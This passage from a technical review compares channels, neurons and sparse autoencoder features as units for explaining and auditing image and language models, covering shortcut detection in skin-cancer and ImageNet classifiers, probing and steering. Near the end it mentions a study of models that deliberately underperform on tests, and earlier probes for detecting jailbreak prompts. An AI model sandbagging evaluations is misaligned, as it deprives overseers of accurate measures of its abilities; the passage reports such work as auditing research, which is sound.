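In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted Cunningham and colleagues' test from text to images. They divided each image into a grid of 16 patches and had a model caption each patch. Using these captions, a language model described each feature from five images and predicted its activations on ten others. The score is again the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

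The experiments covered all 27 combinations of three image models, three datasets and three types of SAE. The SAEs reconstructed 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations, but the average scores were low.

| SAE | Features active at a time | Range of average scores |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | About 50% | 0.15–0.35 |
| Top-k | About 20% | 0.02–0.16 |
| Matching pursuit | About 0.8% | 0.28–0.43 |

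A matching pursuit SAE chooses features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. It had the highest score in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The L1 and top-k SAEs may have done badly because they were hardly sparse (middle column), whereas most SAEs in earlier sections had well under 1% of their features active at a time. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence about the SAEs that researchers normally use.

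The captions may also have lowered the scores, because a caption can leave out the detail that activates a feature. The scores also depend on the language model. For one SAE, the average rose from 0.20 with a small model to 0.35 with a larger one. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, so the scores do depend on the captions. In a survey of 16 people, the language model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with people's scores. The survey covered only 14 images and two features, and the plausible range for the correlation was 0.13 to 0.87.

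Across the 27 combinations, this score didn't correlate strongly with the monosemanticity score, reconstruction quality or any of the other measures. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough to show an SAE is interpretable. Like Klotz and colleagues, they don't include the network's own units in their main comparison, so neurons might score higher or lower than 0.43.

### When channels are good enough

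Channels are most likely to be adequate units of explanation in the late layers of wide, well-trained convolutional classifiers. Some channels there will still be polysemantic, but PURE made a large difference for only a few hundred channels in ResNet-50. Splitting those may be easier than replacing the whole layer with an SAE, which introduces reconstruction error.

Individual channels are less suitable as units of explanation in narrow networks, and in early layers where a property such as the orientation of a curve is spread over several channels. There, the list of relevant channels may be long and their labels misleading. An SAE is worth trying in these cases, provided its features do better than those of an untrained or partly random SAE.

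The coordinates of a vision transformer's residual stream are the weakest candidates for units of explanation. None of DINOv2's coordinates matched a WordNet group, and Kim and colleagues' circuits of such coordinates were much less faithful than circuits of SAE features. MLP neurons may do better, as they did in language models, but the image-model studies above didn't test them.

An analyst can choose between channels and SAE features separately for each prediction. They can use CRP to find the channels that matter for it, then use the polysemanticity score to see which of those channels have mixed examples. If the most relevant channels each have one theme across strong and weak activations, there is little reason to train an SAE for that prediction.

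## What can an auditor find and correct with each kind of unit?

One purpose of explaining a model is to check whether it is right for the wrong reasons. A classifier may, for example, recognise a product by the watermark on its photographs. Auditors have used channels, neurons and SAE features to find such *shortcuts*. Removing a shortcut is often harder than finding it, because the unit involved may also do something useful.

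### A channel with good and bad uses

Achtibat and colleagues found VGG-16's watermark channel by starting from one photograph, which the network labelled "safe" (the kind with a lock). The heatmap marked a watermarked band across the middle of the image. One of the most relevant channels in this band was number 361, the detector of thin white strokes described earlier. The researchers then set the band's 20 most relevant channels to zero, one after another, and concluded that the watermark helped the prediction but did not decide it. They tested only one photograph, so the watermark might still be decisive when the safe itself is harder to see.

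Achtibat and colleagues then searched for the classes in which channel 361 was most relevant. Some of these classes, such as "can opener", contain watermarks, many so faint that people checking the training data could easily have missed them. But the channel also has legitimate uses, helping the network recognise pumas by their whiskers and spider webs by their threads. Removing it could make the model worse at recognising both, so they suggest a correction that applies only to the affected classes.

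An SAE could make this easier if it learned separate features for lettering and whiskers, because an auditor could then remove one and keep the other. But if the layer represents both only as thin white strokes, an SAE would learn one feature for both, and the correction would still have to depend on the class.

### Searching a whole model

SemanticLens, the method behind the clarity scores in the previous section, lets an auditor search for neurons by typing a word such as "watermark", which depends less on luck than starting from one suspicious photograph. It uses a version of CLIP to compare the word with each neuron's example images. Dreyer and colleagues also used it to check the reasons behind a model's predictions for whole classes. For "ox", they listed valid concepts, such as curved horns, and invalid ones, such as palm trees. They then compared every neuron with both lists and used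 CRP to see which neurons mattered for the predictions.

The classifier, a ResNet50, recognized oxen partly through neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, all of which often appear in the training photographs of oxen. The researchers generated images that contained these concepts but no ox. They then measured the AUC, which here is the chance that the "ox" output is higher for a random image of a real ox than for a random generated image. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was above 0.98 when the generated images contained only one of the three concepts, but it fell to 0.91 when they contained all three. With all three, "ox" was also among the model's top five answers for more than half of the images. The researchers checked 26 other classes, and every one relied on some invalid or background concept.

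This kind of search depends on the auditor's list, but it also flags relevant neurons that match nothing on the list so that a person can inspect them. In their study of CLIP, Dreyer and colleagues used a different method to find unexpected SAE features. They measured each feature's average relevance for images of a class, then flagged features whose relevance for another image was more than three standard deviations above that average. For example, if a feature's relevance for a class averages 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.01, a relevance of 0.06 would be flagged.

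They found over 220 failures this way. Some came from words with two meanings, such as "crane", and others from compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat". Text in the image and misleading backgrounds caused the rest. Both search methods would work with either kind of unit, so their success doesn't show whether neurons or SAE features are better for auditing.

### Two classifiers for skin cancer

The same group examined two classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin lesions. They studied the first, a VGG-16 network, with SemanticLens and found neurons in the layer before the output that responded to measuring scales, blue plasters and red skin. According to CRP, the neurons for red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "not melanoma", while those for measuring scales counted slightly more towards melanoma.

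Dreyer and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to prune (permanently switch off) 40 of the layer's 512 neurons. The other was to remove the affected photographs from the training data, paste artificial plasters and similar objects onto random images, and retrain the network. Both improved accuracy on clean test images, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%. (The paper gives one pair of figures for both remedies.)

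Clean images can't show whether a model still uses a shortcut, so the researchers also added scales, plasters or a red tint to test images. Pruning helped only slightly. Adding red still lowered the pruned network's accuracy on non-melanoma images by over 20%, and only retraining made the network much less sensitive. Pruning may have helped so little because many neurons respond slightly to red, but their example images don't show it clearly enough for anyone to label them "red skin".

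The second classifier was linear and used the image embeddings of a CLIP model for skin lesions. Dreyer and colleagues scored SAE features and found that two of the most relevant represented red or pink backgrounds. Adding red to the images lowered accuracy on melanoma from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised it on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier used red as evidence against melanoma, which could lead a doctor to miss a cancer.

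To correct this, the researchers added random amounts of "redness" to the embeddings, so that redness no longer predicted the answer, and retrained the linear classifier. Adding red to the images then lowered melanoma accuracy by 5.1 percentage points instead of 20.6. One of the two colour features now counted towards melanoma, which may be valid if the feature responds to redness in the lesion itself.

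The studies differ in too many ways to show whether SAE features allow better corrections than neurons. One pruned neurons in a convolutional network, while the other retrained a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings. Retraining also worked much better than pruning in the VGG-16 study, which used no SAE. The CLIP study estimated the redness direction from the difference between images that activated the feature strongly and weakly, rather than simply using the feature's decoder vector, and an auditor could do the same with a neuron.

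Adding a red tint made the CLIP classifier miss melanomas, but it made the pruned VGG-16 report melanomas that weren't there. The neurons labelled "red skin" can't explain the VGG-16 result, because they counted against melanoma and pruning had switched them off. Other neurons must have responded to the tint.

A fair comparison would apply each remedy to the same classifier with both kinds of unit. Marks and colleagues came closer to this when they removed a gender bias from a biography classifier, though their comparison may have put neurons at a disadvantage.

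### Do SAE features beat simpler methods?

An auditor who knows what to look for may not need an SAE, because with labelled examples they can train a linear probe directly on the model's activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether probes work better on SAE features. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognising whether a name belongs to a basketball player, and used activations from Gemma-2-9B. Each SAE probe used the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes.

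One study tried five ordinary methods on each of 113 tasks and kept the one that did best on validation data. It then repeated the selection with SAE probes included. The SAE probes did best on validation data for 14 tasks, but including them made the average result on new test data slightly worse. SAE probes also didn't help when training examples were few, unbalanced or partly mislabelled.

SAE probes were often worse when the test data differed from the training data. One feature recognised the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC of 0.99, but the AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the texts into French. The feature did not activate on the French phrase. An auditor reading its description, "mentions of living rooms", would have had no warning of this failure.

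An earlier study found a small advantage for SAE probes, but Kantamneni and colleagues think this may have come from a weak comparison. When SAE probes could use every token in a text and ordinary probes only the last one, SAE probes did better on 19.6% of the datasets. When the ordinary probes could also combine tokens, that share fell to 8.7%.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similar results on a safety task. They trained probes to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, then tested them on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and on harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking for a harmful text in capital letters. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. Probes with about 20 features could, but did clearly worse than the linear probes on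 the new jailbreaks. Further training the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap.

An ordinary probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE seems to have lost information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues made SAE research a lower priority but still expected SAEs to be useful for some tasks.

Some people doubt that probing is a fair test. Marks, replying on LessWrong to the DeepMind results, argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on new data. Marks considers it fairer to let people decide which features a classifier may use, as in the biography experiment. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also objected to using the same layer for every task, since a concept may have a clear feature in one layer but not in another.

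Results on steering, where researchers change activations to influence what a model writes, have become somewhat more favourable to SAE features. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, found that simple methods such as prompting steered language models better than SAE features did. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think poorly labelled features explain part of this. They matched features with the tags people gave to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, a common way to fine-tune a model, but not as well as prompting.

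Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a separate steering strength for each feature, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one for all, so better labels may not explain the whole improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen also kept only the best matches between features and tags, so their result shows that some features steer well but doesn't show that an SAE has a good feature for every concept an auditor might choose. According to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026), combining several similar features works better than using one, which fits the earlier evidence that SAEs often split a concept across features.

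### Finding what nobody was looking for

In these tests, researchers chose a concept and then tried to detect it or make a model write about it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows the right concept in advance. A probe can test whether a model recognises basketball players, but it can't list what else might explain a prediction.

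To find out which properties of a news headline attract readers, researchers trained an SAE on headline embeddings, picked the features that best predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. They used the descriptions as hypotheses, and more of these were statistically significant than hypotheses from topic models or from prompting a language model directly. Researchers at Anthropic studied a model writing a rhyming couplet. A feature for "rabbit", the last word of the second line, was active before the model began that line, which suggested that the model was planning ahead. The researchers confirmed this by intervening on the model.

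Unreliable features are also less of a problem in discovery than in detection, where every missed example is an error. If a feature leads researchers to suspect that headlines about protests attract readers, they can check by labeling the headlines themselves, so it matters little that the feature missed some of them.

This argument explains most of the negative results, but simpler methods can make discoveries too. Kantamneni and colleagues found an SAE feature for ungrammatical text whose activations didn't match many labels in a well-known grammar dataset, often because the labels were wrong. Another feature showed that AI texts ended with a full stop more often than human texts in a dataset containing both. A logistic regression probe also revealed both problems, but the researchers had already found them with the SAE, so we can't tell whether they would have noticed them otherwise. Smith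 and colleagues used SAE features to find misleading formatting differences between their harmful and harmless prompts, but thought they could have found them in other ways with more time.

CRP can also lead to discoveries. Achtibat and colleagues used it to find watermarks in pictures of can openers without being told to look for them. An SAE adds a longer list of candidates, including features that no single channel represents. Neither skin cancer study tests this advantage well, because earlier work had already described red skin as a possible shortcut and the researchers had seen it in VGG-16 before they examined CLIP.

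Marks sees another use, for cases where people know what they want to remove but have no data that isolates it. One example is the biography experiment, where gender and profession always coincided in the training data. Marks thinks more of interpretability's value comes from such cases than from unexpected discoveries. But Marks acknowledges that simply deleting gendered words from the biographies works well, which makes the original result less impressive. Another commenter suspects that auditors could usually create the missing data.

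### What each method costs

CRP needs no new network. One backward pass scores every channel, and another produces the heatmap for a chosen channel. Preparing example images for a VGG-16 took under an hour. CRP does need propagation rules suited to the network's architecture, but once researchers have worked these out, others can reuse them.

An SAE requires training before use, often on billions of activations, and each layer usually needs its own SAE. SAEs also take up storage. The SAE with 30,000 features for a CLIP layer of 1,024 coordinates has an encoder and a decoder of about 31 million numbers each. SAEs of this size for all 24 layers would contain about 1.5 billion numbers, several times as many as CLIP's image encoder. After training, scoring the features for a prediction also takes about one backward pass, so most of the extra computation is in the training.

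Auditors can avoid much of this cost if someone has already published SAEs for the model, as Google has for its Gemma models. If developers then fine-tune the model, auditors may be able to adapt the old SAE. Smith and colleagues found that training an existing SAE further on chat data worked about as well for their probes as training a new one from scratch.

Training SAEs can still take too much time and effort when there are many models to check. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team tried to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests, but did not use SAEs because it would have had to train one for each model. Researchers later examined two of the deceptive models with SAEs and found some suspicious features among the most active ones. But they thought an auditor might also find suspicious-looking features in an honest model, and they could not agree on whether SAEs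 would have helped the team.
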